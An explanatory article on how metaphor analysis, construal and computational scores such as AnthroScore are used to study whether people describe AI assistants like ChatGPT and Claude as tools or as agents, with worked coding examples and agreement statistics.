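# Tool or agent? What metaphor analysis of users' language shows about how people conceive AI assistants

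## The question and the ideas the method rests on

Metaphor analysis is a way to find out how people think about something from the metaphors they use to describe it. It comes from cognitive linguistics, whose practitioners treat patterns of speech as evidence of patterns of thought. Researchers now apply it to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to learn whether users think of them as tools or as agents that act by themselves.

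Two tenants who want their deposits back each type the facts into ChatGPT, ask for a firm letter to the landlord, and send the result. When a friend asks how it went, the first says "I used ChatGPT to write the letter" and the second says "ChatGPT wrote me the letter". Both describe the same events, but in the first sentence the person writes using a program, while in the second the program writes and the person receives the letter. The second tenant may believe something about ChatGPT that the first does not, perhaps that it is a sort of clerk, or may just have said the sentence that came to mind. To infer beliefs from wording, analysts rely on two ideas from cognitive linguistics, conceptual metaphor and construal.

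### Conceptual metaphor

In *Metaphors We Live By*, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson (1980) argued that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought, though people usually think of it as poetic decoration. They described it as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Their best-known example is ARGUMENT IS WAR, where the capitals mark a metaphor in people's thinking rather than a particular sentence. English speakers attack positions and shoot down objections, and on this account they also argue accordingly, with an opponent, a strategy and a winner.

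Most analysts take their vocabulary from a later essay, Lakoff's *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (1993). The target is the thing a person is trying to understand, the source is the thing they understand it through, and the mapping is the set of correspondences between the two. Lakoff warns against confusing a mapping with its name. Suppose the second tenant thinks of ChatGPT in terms of AN AI ASSISTANT IS AN EMPLOYEE. The name alone tells an analyst little. The mapping would run roughly like this:

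- the tenant corresponds to the employer
- ChatGPT corresponds to the employee
- the typed request corresponds to the assignment
- the letter corresponds to the finished work
- a wrong date in the letter corresponds to carelessness on the job

People also use these correspondences to reason. In Lakoff's example, LOVE IS A JOURNEY, a couple who say "we're stuck" can reason as if they were in a stalled car, which they can try to get moving, stay in or leave. An employer who gets poor work back can explain the assignment again, do the job alone or give it to somebody else. Similarly, the tenant with a feeble letter can reword the request, write the letter alone or try another chatbot. The mapping also explains why people would immediately understand a remark like "I've put ChatGPT on probation", even if they had never heard it before.

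A metaphor always fits its target only partially. If the fit were total, Lakoff and Johnson point out, the one thing would simply be the other, and time is not really money, because wasted time cannot be refunded. Similarly, unlike an employee, ChatGPT is not paid and cannot resign. Even where the correspondences hold, a speaker who relies on them attends to some aspects of the target and loses sight of others, which Lakoff and Johnson call highlighting and hiding. The employee metaphor highlights delegating a task and the quality of the result, but hides the tenant's own share in the letter (the facts, the tone, the decision to send it) and the company that built the program. A tenant who called ChatGPT a typewriter would instead overlook that most of the wording was not the tenant's.

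EMPLOYEE is a personification, a metaphor whose source is a person. The analysis should also identify what kind of person, because Lakoff and Johnson insist that each personification picks out different aspects of people. Speakers who say that inflation has robbed them or outwitted the economists are treating it specifically as an adversary, which prepares them to accept a "war" on inflation. Similarly, users who all personify ChatGPT might agree on very little about it. One who calls it an employee carries over competence and a readiness to take orders, one who calls it a friend carries over affection, and one who calls it a con artist carries over an intention to deceive.

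It can also be hard to tell whether a comparison is a metaphor. Lakoff and Johnson require that the two things differ in kind and that only some parts of the source carry over, and they concede that many cases fall between metaphor and plain category membership. "ChatGPT is an employee" is clearly a metaphor. "ChatGPT is a tool" may be no more metaphorical than "a hammer is a tool", if software counts as a tool. "ChatGPT is an assistant" falls in between, now that "assistant" is the ordinary name for a type of product. An analyst who collects only metaphors will therefore tend to miss people who call the program a tool and mean it literally.

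Why think that any of this talk reflects thought? Lakoff and Johnson's argument is that people communicate with the same system of concepts they use for thinking and acting, so that language is good evidence of what the system is like. Lakoff lists five kinds of support:

- families of related word senses
- patterns of inference that people carry from one domain to another
- new metaphors that hearers grasp instantly
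- the ways word meanings shift over time
- psychological experiments

He relies mostly on the first three. They reasonably support the claim that English speakers, as a group, share certain mappings, since dozens of expressions describe love as a journey and that would be an odd coincidence. They are much weaker evidence of what one tenant believes at a given moment, because the tenant may have learned the phrase along with the rest of English.

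### Construal

"ChatGPT wrote me the letter" differs from the first tenant's sentence in how it assigns the roles, though it doesn't explicitly mention employees or anything else that ChatGPT is supposed to resemble. In *Cognitive Grammar*, Ronald Langacker (2008) holds that an expression's meaning consists of some content and a way of construing that content. By construal he means people's ability to conceive and portray the same situation in different ways. For example, a speaker can describe the same glass as half full or half empty.

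Langacker illustrates doers and means with three sentences that can describe the same accident, "Floyd broke the glass with a hammer", "A hammer broke the glass" and "The glass broke". The speaker decides how much of the chain from Floyd to hammer to glass to mention, and by default the English subject is whichever of the mentioned participants is most like a doer. The tenants can likewise say "I wrote the letter with ChatGPT", "ChatGPT wrote the letter" or "The letter turned out well". Some situations favour one choice of subject, but for Langacker the choice is always the speaker's and "never inherent in the situation described".

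The subject of an action verb doesn't need a mind either. In ordinary English, a dishwasher, a hailstorm or a baseball can break a glass. Speakers can therefore easily make ChatGPT the subject of such a verb, and the second tenant may mean no more by it than people mean when they say the dishwasher broke the glass.

English speakers accept some instruments as the subject of an action verb but not others. The linguist Grimm discusses a contrast from earlier work on verbs. A worker can move dirt with a crane or a shovel, but speakers accept "the crane moved the dirt" and balk at "the shovel moved the dirt". "The pen wrote the letter" sounds wrong in the same way, but "ChatGPT wrote the letter" does not. This supports the modest conclusion that speakers apparently class ChatGPT with the crane, as a device that does a good part of the job once somebody sets it going.

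Some wordings don't show whether a user thinks of an assistant as a tool or an agent. Lakoff and Johnson observe that English, like most languages, uses the same word to introduce an instrument and a companion, as in "slice salami *with* a knife" and "go to the movies *with* Sally". They attribute this to a metaphor, AN INSTRUMENT IS A COMPANION. Someone who says "I wrote the letter with ChatGPT" could therefore be thinking of it as a pen or as a co-author.

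The choice of doer also affects blame. Xposition, an online reference work on prepositions, notes that speakers can play down the role of the person using an instrument by presenting the instrument as the instigator, as when they say a hammer broke a window. A tenant facing an angry landlord might say "ChatGPT put in the bit about court" to play down their own role. Speakers just as commonly do the opposite, naming the person in charge and leaving out whoever or whatever carried out the act. "Nixon bombed Hanoi" is normal English although Nixon flew no plane, and Lakoff and Johnson hold that people who talk this way also think of Nixon as doing the bombing and consider him responsible for it. A tenant who says "I wrote the letter" without mentioning ChatGPT likewise takes full responsibility for it.

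### Tool, agent and "agent-like"

A tool construal, then, is wording that presents the AI as the means by which a person does something, as in "I used ChatGPT to write the letter". An agent construal is wording that presents the AI as the doer, as in "ChatGPT wrote me the letter". An agent in this grammatical sense need not think or feel anything. (It also need not be an "AI agent" in the software industry's sense, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision.)

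The trouble is that "agent" suggests a good deal more than grammar, and there is a reason for it. Lakoff and Johnson list a dozen features of the typical case in which somebody causes something, such as a child throwing a bottle. The child has a goal and a plan, controls the movement, supplies the energy, watches the result and is the one mainly responsible. In daily life these features turn up together so regularly that people experience them as a single whole and seldom have to ask which of them they mean. With ChatGPT they do have to ask. To call someone's view of it "agent-like" could mean that the person credits it with any of five things:

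1. Causing events. "ChatGPT got the date wrong." Someone can accept this and deny that it did anything undirected, since the tenant had asked for a date and it supplied one.
2. Acting without direction. "It added a paragraph about small claims court that I never asked for." Here nobody ordered the particular act. But a robot vacuum cleaner also sets off down the hall without orders, and its owner need not suppose that it wants to get anywhere.
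3. Having goals or beliefs. "It thinks my landlord is a company, and it's trying to scare them." People say such things of chess programs, quite seriously and to good effect in predicting the next move, while denying that the program minds losing.
4. Feeling. "It was pleased when I thanked it." A person might believe this and still not hold ChatGPT to account for the letter. Most people think that dogs have feelings, and they send the bill for the chewed sofa to the owner.
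5. Bearing responsibility. "It's ChatGPT's fault that he's threatening to sue." Someone could say this and reject feeling altogether, as people do when they blame an oil company for a spill.

That last case shows that the five do not form a single scale. Researchers often arrange AI metaphors along one, and *Metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public that surveys recent studies, describes a scale that runs from tool through organism and human to mythical being. Such a scale is useful for sorting metaphors, but it cannot place a user who thinks that ChatGPT bears responsibility and feels nothing, or one who thinks the reverse.

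Linguists also have reason to divide "agent" into separate properties. Suozzi and Lebani note that an instrument in the middle of a causal chain causes something, as a typical agent does, but lacks will and sentience. In *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025) built 39 pairs of Italian sentences in which the same instrument appears once as the subject and once in a phrase like "with a hammer". They asked 93 people how far the agents, the instruments in each position and the things acted upon showed each of five properties from a list by the linguist David Dowty. These are not exactly the five properties above, but the study is relevant here because it asks about each property separately instead of inferring them all from the grammatical subject.

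### From words to conduct

A researcher has to make four inferences to conclude from the tenants' sentences that one tenant will rely on ChatGPT more than the other.

An analyst first has to establish whether the words are the speaker's own. If the friend had asked "What did ChatGPT write for you?", the second tenant's answer would merely repeat the friend's wording. The analyst needs a record of what prompted the remark, and enough of the surrounding conversation to tell whether the speaker was joking or describing what happened.

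Next, the analyst codes a metaphor or construal, which means assigning it to the words by a written set of rules. To check the coding, a second analyst can apply the same rules and see whether the results match. "ChatGPT wrote me the letter" is easy to code as an agent construal, but it is much less clear whether "wrote me" should also be coded as AN AI ASSISTANT IS AN EMPLOYEE.

To find out how a speaker conceives of the assistant, the researcher needs evidence of a different kind from the coded sentences, such as the tenant's answer to a direct question about whether ChatGPT wanted the landlord to pay. Agreement between analysts is not enough, because two analysts can code a sentence the same way and both be wrong about the speaker. More sentences of the same kind will not settle the question either.

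The last link is the speaker's expectations and conduct. Lakoff and Johnson maintain that people act in line with how they conceive of things, and often they do. But the second tenant might check every line before posting the letter, as a wary employer would, while the first trusts the tool and sends it unread. To find out which of them checks, a researcher would have to watch what they do, or at least ask them.

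Users' metaphors matter in practice to the people who design an assistant's character, who choose its name and tone, whether it calls itself "I", and whether it apologises. Making Science Public reports a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the warmth and competence implied by people's metaphors for AI predicted their trust in it and their adoption of it, even after accounting for demographics. This is a correlation, and people who already trust a chatbot may choose more favourable metaphors for it. The same survey describes findings from education research that human-like and social metaphors contribute to overtrust. It also summarises an argument by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch that, in radiology, words like "assistant" and "ally" allow responsibility to shift away from the doctor, whereas "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor.

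Designers should respond differently depending on which of the five attributions users are making. Tenants who say "ChatGPT wrote it" may mean only that the program produced the words, which is no cause for concern. But if they mean that ChatGPT is responsible for the contents, they have less reason to read the letter before sending it to the landlord, and the designer has a reason to make the assistant tell them to read it.

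## How an analyst codes a sentence by hand

An analyst coding "ChatGPT wrote me the letter" could mark the metaphorical words, record who the grammar presents as the doer, or note which human qualities the wording gives the program. Each task has its own rules, and the results often differ. For example, a sentence can present an AI as the doer without containing any metaphor, or compare it to a person without presenting it as doing anything.

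### Finding the metaphorical words

The Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, published the best-known procedure for finding metaphors in a text. Its members were metaphor scholars who thought that researchers in their field relied too much on intuition and often gave no criteria for calling a word metaphorical. An analyst who follows the procedure works like this:

1. Read the whole text to get a general understanding of it.
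2. Divide it into lexical units. Most are single words, but "let alone" counts as one unit because its parts do not add up to its meaning.
3. Establish what each unit means in this context.
4. Check whether the unit has a more basic meaning in other contexts today. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, closer to bodily action or historically older. They need not be the most frequent.
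5. If it has one, decide whether the two meanings contrast and whether a reader can understand the contextual one by comparing it with the basic one. If both hold, mark the unit as metaphorical.

The group demonstrates this on a newspaper sentence that begins "For years, Sonia Gandhi has struggled to convince Indians". The basic meaning of "struggle" is to use physical strength against someone. Readers can understand political difficulty in terms of a physical fight, so the group marks the word as metaphorical. It does not mark "for", which fails the last step. The basic meaning of "for", as in "a cup of tea for you", introduces a person who receives something. That contrasts with a stretch of time, but the group finds no way to understand one through the other. It marks six of the sentence's 27 units.

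Now suppose a programmer tells a colleague "Claude wrote the function", meaning that Claude produced a piece of program code. The basic meaning of "write" is presumably to form letters on a surface by hand. Producing code contrasts with that, and a reader can understand it by comparison, so an analyst could reasonably mark "wrote" as metaphorical. But the analyst would have to mark it in "Priya wrote the function" too, since Priya formed no letters by hand either. The mark reflects how English speakers talk about code, and it is no evidence that the programmer sees Claude as a person. (Whether "wrote" is a metaphor at all when software does the writing is a further question.)

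*MIPVU* (Steen, Dorst and colleagues, 2019) gives instructions for an extended version of MIP (the "VU" is from VU University Amsterdam) that also covers similes. In "it's like an intern", the word "intern" has its ordinary meaning, so an analyst following MIP finds no contrast and leaves it unmarked. A MIPVU coder marks "intern" as a direct metaphor and "like" as a signal of comparison, if the two things compared belong to different domains. "Claude is like ChatGPT" would not qualify, and coders could disagree about "Claude is like Google".

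The rule for similes makes little difference in everyday texts. *Metaphor in usage*, a study of four samples of about 47,000 words each from the British National Corpus, found that one in every seven and a half units was metaphor-related, and most of these were not similes. At that rate, a 300-word message contains about 40 such units, and the analyst has to pick out the few that concern the AI. But the simile rule is essential for studies that ask people to complete "AI is like ...", because nearly every answer is a simile.

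The manual also covers inanimate subjects with human verbs, such as "this essay thinks". An analyst can read "thinks" as a metaphor that personifies the essay, or read "this essay" as a metonymy, an expression that refers to one thing by naming something connected with it. In the second reading, "this essay" means the essay's author, and "thinks" is literal. Steen and colleagues tell coders to mark "thinks" anyway and add a note that it may be a personification. They settle some other doubtful cases the same way, under the motto "When In Doubt, Leave It In". A count of personifications made this way is therefore closer to a maximum than to a best estimate.

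The metonymic reading suits some verbs much better than others when the subject is an AI assistant. "Claude won't discuss that" may well mean that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has decided that Claude shouldn't. "Claude thinks I'm a lawyer" can hardly mean that Anthropic thinks so, because nobody there has thought about whether this user is a lawyer.

The two procedures can give opposite answers. MIP treats a noun and a verb with the same form as one unit, so the Pragglejaz Group can trace "squirrel away savings" to the animal. MIPVU coders normally compare verbs only with verbs. If a user complains that Claude "parroted" the question, an MIP analyst compares the verb with the noun for the bird and marks it as metaphorical. A MIPVU coder does not mark it if the dictionary gives the verb only one meaning, to repeat without thinking.

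### From a metaphorical word to a conceptual metaphor

After marking "refused" in "it refused" as metaphorical, an analyst needs a further step to infer the conceptual metaphor AN AI ASSISTANT IS AN EMPLOYEE. The Pragglejaz Group explicitly leaves that step out and notes that speakers can use metaphorical language without any metaphorical concept if neither they nor their hearers process it as a metaphor. Steen and colleagues ask only whether a mapping could "potentially" explain a word, and they call the link between linguistic and conceptual metaphor tenuous.

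Steen (2007), in *Finding Metaphor in Discourse*, treats the move from words to conceptual structures as a task of its own. Steen's method for it has five steps, which for "it refused" would run roughly as follows:

1. Find the metaphorical word, "refused".
2. Spell out the idea: the program refused the request.
3. Turn it into an open comparison: what the program did with the request is like what somebody or something does when refusing.
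4. Fill in the blanks: the program's returning an apology in place of code is like an employee's declining a task.
5. List the correspondences: program and employee, request and task, apology and answer.

The analyst supplies the employee when filling in the blanks, since nothing in the sentence specifies one. Banks refuse loans, horses refuse fences and old cars refuse to start, so a second analyst could follow the same steps without error and choose any of these instead. Analysts also have to decide how general the name should be. Making Science Public derives CHATBOTS ARE HUMANS from "Claude came up with a really great idea", but CHATBOTS ARE COLLEAGUES would fit just as well and would carry over more specific expectations. Naming the conceptual metaphor is therefore less reliable than marking the word, because a coder can check a word's basic meaning in a dictionary but has no reference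 work for what a speaker had in mind.

In *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse* (methaodos, 2024), Esbrí-Blasco tries to make the step more systematic with semantic frames. A frame is a body of knowledge about a type of situation, including the roles in it. Esbrí-Blasco collected posts about AI published from 2017 to 2024 on technology and general-interest blogs, found metaphors with an adapted MIP, and matched the roles in each source frame with roles in the use or development of AI. The six resulting metaphors present AI as a slave taking orders, a guide dog, a copilot, an alien invader, a garden and a course of steroids.

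The guide dog metaphor shows the benefit of frames. AI corresponds to the dog and the user to the blind person. The dog's keen senses correspond to AI's ability to find patterns in data, its schooling to the model's training, and the person's choice of route to the user's final decision. This mapping is far more informative than AI IS AN ANIMAL. The text also supports it well, because the blogger explicitly compares AI to a guide dog and adds that "the human partner is in charge".

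Other cases have weaker support. In one of the three quotations for the alien metaphor, AI "is invading all areas of our lives", with no mention of aliens. Armies, weeds and viruses also invade, so the link to aliens came from the analyst.

The slave metaphor is hard to code as either tool or agent. Esbrí-Blasco concludes that it reinforces a view of AI as a mere tool without agency, but a slave is a person, and the blogger quoted for this metaphor worries about AI slaves "developing their own will". The coding therefore depends on whether the analyst applies a slave's obedience to AI, which suggests a tool, or the possibility of revolt, which suggests an agent.

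The study also cannot show how common any of these views are. Esbrí-Blasco selected metaphors for their richness and relevance, and left out AI IS A TOOL as too schematic to capture the study's concerns. The twelve quotations come from nine posts, and three of the six metaphors rest on a single post each. Esbrí-Blasco also reports no check by a second coder. The study does show that people have made these comparisons, and how an analyst can spell them out.

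### Coding who does what

Analysts capture the difference between "I used Claude" and "Claude did it" with transitivity analysis, a method that the linguist Michael Halliday developed. The analyst splits a text into clauses, classifies the verb in each, and labels the participants according to the verb's type. Halliday's main types are verbs of doing ("write"), sensing ("think"), saying ("tell") and being or having ("is"). A verb of doing has a doer and often something the doer affects, and the means gets a separate label. The analyst also notes whether each clause is active or passive, because a passive clause can leave out the doer, as in "the function was written overnight".

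The type of verb matters because some types restrict their subjects more than others. For Halliday, the subject of a sensing verb, such as "thinks", has to be something the speaker treats as conscious. Verbs of saying are less restrictive, since a clock can say that it's half past ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that "says" gives ChatGPT an agent role in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", and that active verbs may presuppose someone acting intentionally. The sentence does make ChatGPT the source of the statement, but people also use "says" for encyclopedias, so it is weak evidence that they credit ChatGPT with intentions. "Thinks" is somewhat better evidence that they credit it with a mind.

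Theo van Leeuwen's categories for social actors also cover the people whom a sentence leaves out. Van Leeuwen devised them to study how texts represent people, and researchers have since applied them to Twitter posts about AI. An actor is personalised if the wording presents it as a human being, for example with a personal name. An actor is excluded if the text leaves it out. Backgrounding is a milder form of exclusion, in which the text omits the actor from one act but mentions it elsewhere, so that readers can work out who was involved. In "Claude wrote the function", the programmer is backgrounded if an earlier message said "I need a function that adds up hours", and fully excluded if the sentence stands alone. Anthropic is excluded in both cases, but how the analyst codes the programmer depends on how much of the conversation the analyst reads.

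Coders need to apply these categories carefully when the actor is a program. "Claude" is a human name, so a coder who relies on names will code every mention of it as personalised. A study that compared Claude's users with ChatGPT's this way would mostly measure the companies' choice of product names. Van Leeuwen also has a category for sentences that name an instrument instead of the person using it, such as "a shell hit the market", which doesn't say who fired the shell. A coder could put "Claude wrote the function" in this category, as an impersonal reference to the programmer.

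Dowty's agent properties, which Suozzi and colleagues used in their study of Italian instruments, offer a more graded test. The analyst asks which of these the verb implies about its subject:

- volition, or taking part on purpose
- sentience, or being aware of something
- causation, or bringing about an event or a change in something else
- movement

Dowty adds, more tentatively, that the subject exists independently of the event. A verb can imply some of these properties without the others. "Floyd broke the glass" implies causation but not volition, because Floyd may have done it by accident. Dowty uses the properties to explain which participant becomes the subject, usually the one with the most of them. An analyst of AI talk can use them to record how much a wording implies, though sentience covers both believing and feeling, and responsibility is not on the list.

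### Sorting wording by human quality

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender (2026) start from the human characteristic that a wording implies. According to Making Science Public, they worked at the level of single words across news articles, company blogs and academic papers. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists their eight categories, which are, with some of the examples:

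- cognizer: "intelligent", "learning", "believing"
- products of cognition: "skills", "capabilities"
- emotion: "struggling", "caring"
- communication: "answering", "explaining"
- agent: "helping", "facilitating"
- human role analogy: "tutor", "assistant"
- names and pronouns: a human name, or "who" in "who's right?"
- biological metaphors: "seeing", "consuming information"

The list has no category for tools, so "I used Claude" simply gets no mark. This makes sense given what the three want, which is for writers to avoid anthropomorphic wording. For the agent category, they suggest changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which replaces an agent construal with a tool construal. (Glessmer has now resolved to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", on the grounds that companies sell these things for profit and do not hand them out for everyone's benefit.)

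The categories overlap, so coders should be free to give one sentence several marks. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier list of four categories (cognizer, agency, biological metaphors and communicator) and conceded that a computer that "decides" is both a cognizer and an agent. The categories in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), where a language model did the coding and people checked 100 samples, are not mutually exclusive either.

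To rely less on intuition, Inie and colleagues looked verbs up in FrameNet, a database of semantic frames. The entry for "imagine", for example, includes a role called Cognizer. If the AI fills that role in a sentence, the wording attributes cognition to it. The test identifies verbs of thinking well, but it cannot show whether the speaker meant the verb seriously.

Some researchers have also tried to code how seriously the language is meant. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) separates task-based anthropomorphism, which is humanising language about what a system does, from high anthropomorphism, which implies thought, feeling or human likeness. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) describes a study of news websites that separates "anthropomorphism of convenience" from the genuine projection of thinking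 and feeling onto the technology. This second distinction is close to what researchers most want to know, but convenience and projection can produce the same sentence, and a coder who has only the sentence must guess which one is behind it.

### Six remarks about Claude

Suppose a programmer who builds billing software for law firms makes six remarks about Claude to a colleague. The table gives one defensible coding of each, using Dowty's first four agent properties and the categories of Inie, Zukerman and Bender.

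| Remark | Metaphorical word | Verb type and Claude's role | Agent properties | Category | Construal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran it through Claude" | "ran", "through" | doing; the means | none | none, or name | tool |
| "Claude wrote the function" | "wrote" (doubtful) | doing; the doer | causation | agent, name | agent |
| "it needs more context" | none, or "needs" | having; the thing that lacks something | none | agent (doubtful) | neither |
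| "it refused" | "refused" | saying; the speaker | volition, sentience | communication, agent | agent |
| "it thinks I'm a lawyer" | "thinks" | sensing; the thinker | sentience | cognizer | neither |
| "it's my intern" | "intern" | being; the thing described | none | human role analogy | neither |

Claude does nothing in the last two remarks, so neither is an agent construal, but the programmer attributes a belief to Claude in one and compares it to a person in the other. Adding the properties into a single score also loses information. "It's my intern" scores zero, the same as "I ran it through Claude", because the comparison to a person is in the noun and the test covers only the verb. "Claude wrote the function" and "it thinks I'm a lawyer" both score one, for unrelated reasons. An analyst who wants to know what the programmer attributes to Claude should keep the properties separate.

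Two competent coders would probably agree that "I ran it through Claude" treats Claude as a tool. They could still disagree about the name, which one might mark as human and the other ignore as a brand.

Two coders might disagree about whether "Claude wrote the function" implies volition. People normally write on purpose, so one coder might add volition and sentience to causation. The other might reply that a computer also "writes" a file to disk, so the verb implies neither volition nor sentience.

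The dispute over "it needs more context" is whether "needs" implies wanting. People say that a car needs petrol without meaning that it has desires. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) gives "AI systems need more and more power every year" as an example of treating a system as an agent, so a coder who follows it would mark "needs". A coder who follows the 2024 rules probably would not, because Inie and colleagues limited agency there to wording with some degree of intention or independence. They did so because machines can actively process things without anyone attributing human capabilities to them.

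How to code "it refused" depends largely on what happened. If Claude replied that it would not help to backdate an invoice, "refused" describes the reply fairly well, and a coder might record volition. If the programmer had merely hit a usage limit, "refused" is used as it is when a car refuses to start. "It" could also stand for Anthropic and its policies, in which case the verb is literal. A coder who sees only the two words can't tell which reading is right.

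In "It thinks I'm a lawyer", "thinks" is easy to code as a verb of thinking. But coders who have to choose between projection and convenience would disagree, because the programmer may mean that Claude has a belief or only that its answers have started to cite case law. Both coders would mark "intern" as a metaphor, but one might name it AN AI ASSISTANT IS AN EMPLOYEE and the other AN AI ASSISTANT IS A LEARNER. An employee's job is to do the work, while a learner is there to improve and needs someone to check the results.

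### Measuring agreement

Coders can agree often by luck, especially when most sentences get the same code. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 sentences as personifications. If they marked at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The Pragglejaz Group cites a common view that a kappa of 0.80 or more is adequate, 0.60 to 0.80 is marginal, and anything lower is unreliable.

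Six members of the group independently coded two texts, a newspaper article of 676 words and a television discussion of 668. All six agreed on about 85% of the words, but most of those were words that none of them considered metaphorical. Kappa was 0.70 or 0.72 for the article and 0.56 or 0.62 for the discussion, depending on how it was calculated. These figures are modest for experts who had worked on the procedure together for five years. The group expected agreement to improve if the coders discussed their answers, but did not measure it afterwards.

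Agreement on anthropomorphic language looks similar. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* codes news about AI for danger and anthropomorphism, and its results show why correcting for chance agreement matters. At one level of the coding, raw agreement rose from 78.5% for coverage before ChatGPT to 81.5% for coverage after it, while kappa fell from 0.675 to 0.637.

For *AnthroScore* (2024), a paper that introduces a computed measure of anthropomorphism, two experts judged whether sentences implied that something could feel, act on its surroundings or hold beliefs. On a random sample of 300, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.40 at first. They discussed their disagreements, coded the sentences again and reached 0.87. Discussion can therefore bring two coders to a shared interpretation, but the first score better indicates what a new coder would do with the same instructions.

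Kappa can also hide a difference in how readily coders see metaphors. The Pragglejaz Group checked for this with Cochran's Q, which tests whether coders mark similar proportions of words, and found significant differences in both texts. In the television discussion, one analyst marked 34 words as metaphorical and another marked 97. In the group's experience, such tendencies persist. If the first analyst coded the programmers in a study and the second coded the lawyers, the lawyers could appear to use nearly three times as many metaphors even if both groups talked alike. Researchers who compare groups of users should therefore have every coder code texts from each group, preferably without knowing who wrote what.

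## Scoring agent-like language by computer

Hand coding is too slow for a hundred thousand forum posts about chatbots. Researchers can instead use a computer to test which pronoun would fit in place of the chatbot's name, count verbs such as "think" and "want", or have a language model follow the coder's instructions. None of these methods directly measures whether a speaker presents the AI as a tool or as an agent.

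### The pronoun test

English speakers normally call people "he" or "she" and things "it". In *AnthroScore*, Myra Cheng, Kristina Gligorić, Tiziano Piccardi and Dan Jurafsky turn this habit into a measure. If "she" would fit well in place of a chatbot's name, the rest of the sentence is presumably wording that people normally use about a person. To estimate how well each pronoun fits, they use RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in missing words. For "Claude refused to write the invoice", the calculation works like this:

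1. Replace the mention of the AI with a blank: "___ refused to write the invoice".
2. Have RoBERTa assign each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank.
3. Add up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her", and separately those of "it" and "its".
4. Divide the first total by the second and take the natural logarithm.

score = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

Suppose the human pronouns get a total of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10. The score is the logarithm of their ratio, 3, which is about 1.1. Swapping the totals would give −1.1, and equal totals give zero. The other 0.60 belongs to words such as "they" or "Microsoft" and does not count, so a sentence where pronouns barely fit, with totals of 0.003 and 0.001, also scores 1.1. To score a whole text, the researcher averages the scores of its sentences.

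Cheng and colleagues checked the scores against the labels of the two experts mentioned earlier, both co-authors, who coded 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences that the experts considered anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But the average in the random sample was −3.28, which means that in a typical sentence RoBERTa gave "it" about 27 times the probability of the human pronouns, so a sentence could score above average while "it" was still far more probable. The check supports using the score to compare sentences or collections of text, but it does not show that zero is the point where a writer stops treating something as a thing.

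They then scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023. Scores rose over the period. Language models scored higher than other software but lower than people. News headlines about the papers scored higher than the abstracts. High-scoring sentences typically used verbs such as "fool" and "decide", while low-scoring ones used verbs such as "use" and "propose".

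One of the high-scoring news sentences begins "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". The writer denies that the models think, but the sentence presumably scores high because most sentences about failing to think are about people. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the writer attributes agent-like qualities to the AI.

### Human-like and agent-like

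The score contrasts humans with non-humans, but many agents are not human. The table applies the test to five familiar cases, and its third column gives the pronoun an English speaker would probably put in the blank.

| Who or what | Sentence | Likely pronoun | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | "___ barked until I opened the door" | "he", "she" or "it" | agent |
| a company | "___ raised its prices and blamed the weather" | "it" | agent |
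| a ghost | "___ slams the cellar door every night" | "he", "she" or "it" | agent |
| a calculator | "The cashier took ___ out of the drawer to add up the bill" | "it" | tool |
| a slave | "The owner keeps ___ with the ploughs and rents him out by the day" | "him" | tool |

The company acts, pursues profit and can be sued, but it would probably get a low score. The slave would get a high score even though the owner treats him as equipment. The score would fall if the owner wrote "rents it out", and Cheng and colleagues adapted their method from one for measuring dehumanising language. But the score would probably also fall if the owner called the slave vermin, so a low score does not specifically show that the writer sees something as a tool.

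The dog's score would depend largely on who is writing, since owners tend to say "he" or "she" and strangers tend to call the same dog "it". The ghost would score higher if the sentence identified it as someone's grandmother. Only the calculator would get the score that a researcher interested in tools would want, and changing the verb could change that. The blank in "___ got the total wrong again" is likely to be filled with "he" or "she", because it is usually people who get totals wrong, but someone who says this of a calculator need not think that it is a person.

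The pronouns "its" for the company and "him" for the slave also give away the answer, because the procedure hides only the name and leaves the writer's other pronouns in place. In a worked example from Darwin, Cheng and colleagues blank out "the tortoise" but keep "he buries his head in the water", so the score partly reflects Darwin's choice of pronoun. That choice is decent evidence of how Darwin wrote about tortoises, but a researcher could get the same evidence more simply by counting pronouns.

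An earlier method, in *Living Machines* (Coll Ardanuy, Nanni and colleagues, 2020), lets a model fill the blank with any word, not only a pronoun, and then calculates how far the most likely words name living things. It distinguishes animacy from humanness, so something can count as animate without being human-like, but not the reverse. This handles the dog better, but it still doesn't separate tools from agents, because the slave is also alive.

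Among the 400 sentences they labelled, Cheng and colleagues found some that described software as a tool and also implied that it could think or feel. They counted these as anthropomorphic, so under their definition an anthropomorphic sentence can also contain a tool construal.

### What the score misses

*AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) tested both methods on 600 hand-labelled examples from AI paper abstracts. AnthroScore flagged few of them. When the humanising wording was a verb or an adjective, it made no false detections but missed most cases. It found about 11% of the phrases that give AI a human role, such as "the AI coach", and 2% of those that credit it with human abilities, such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities".

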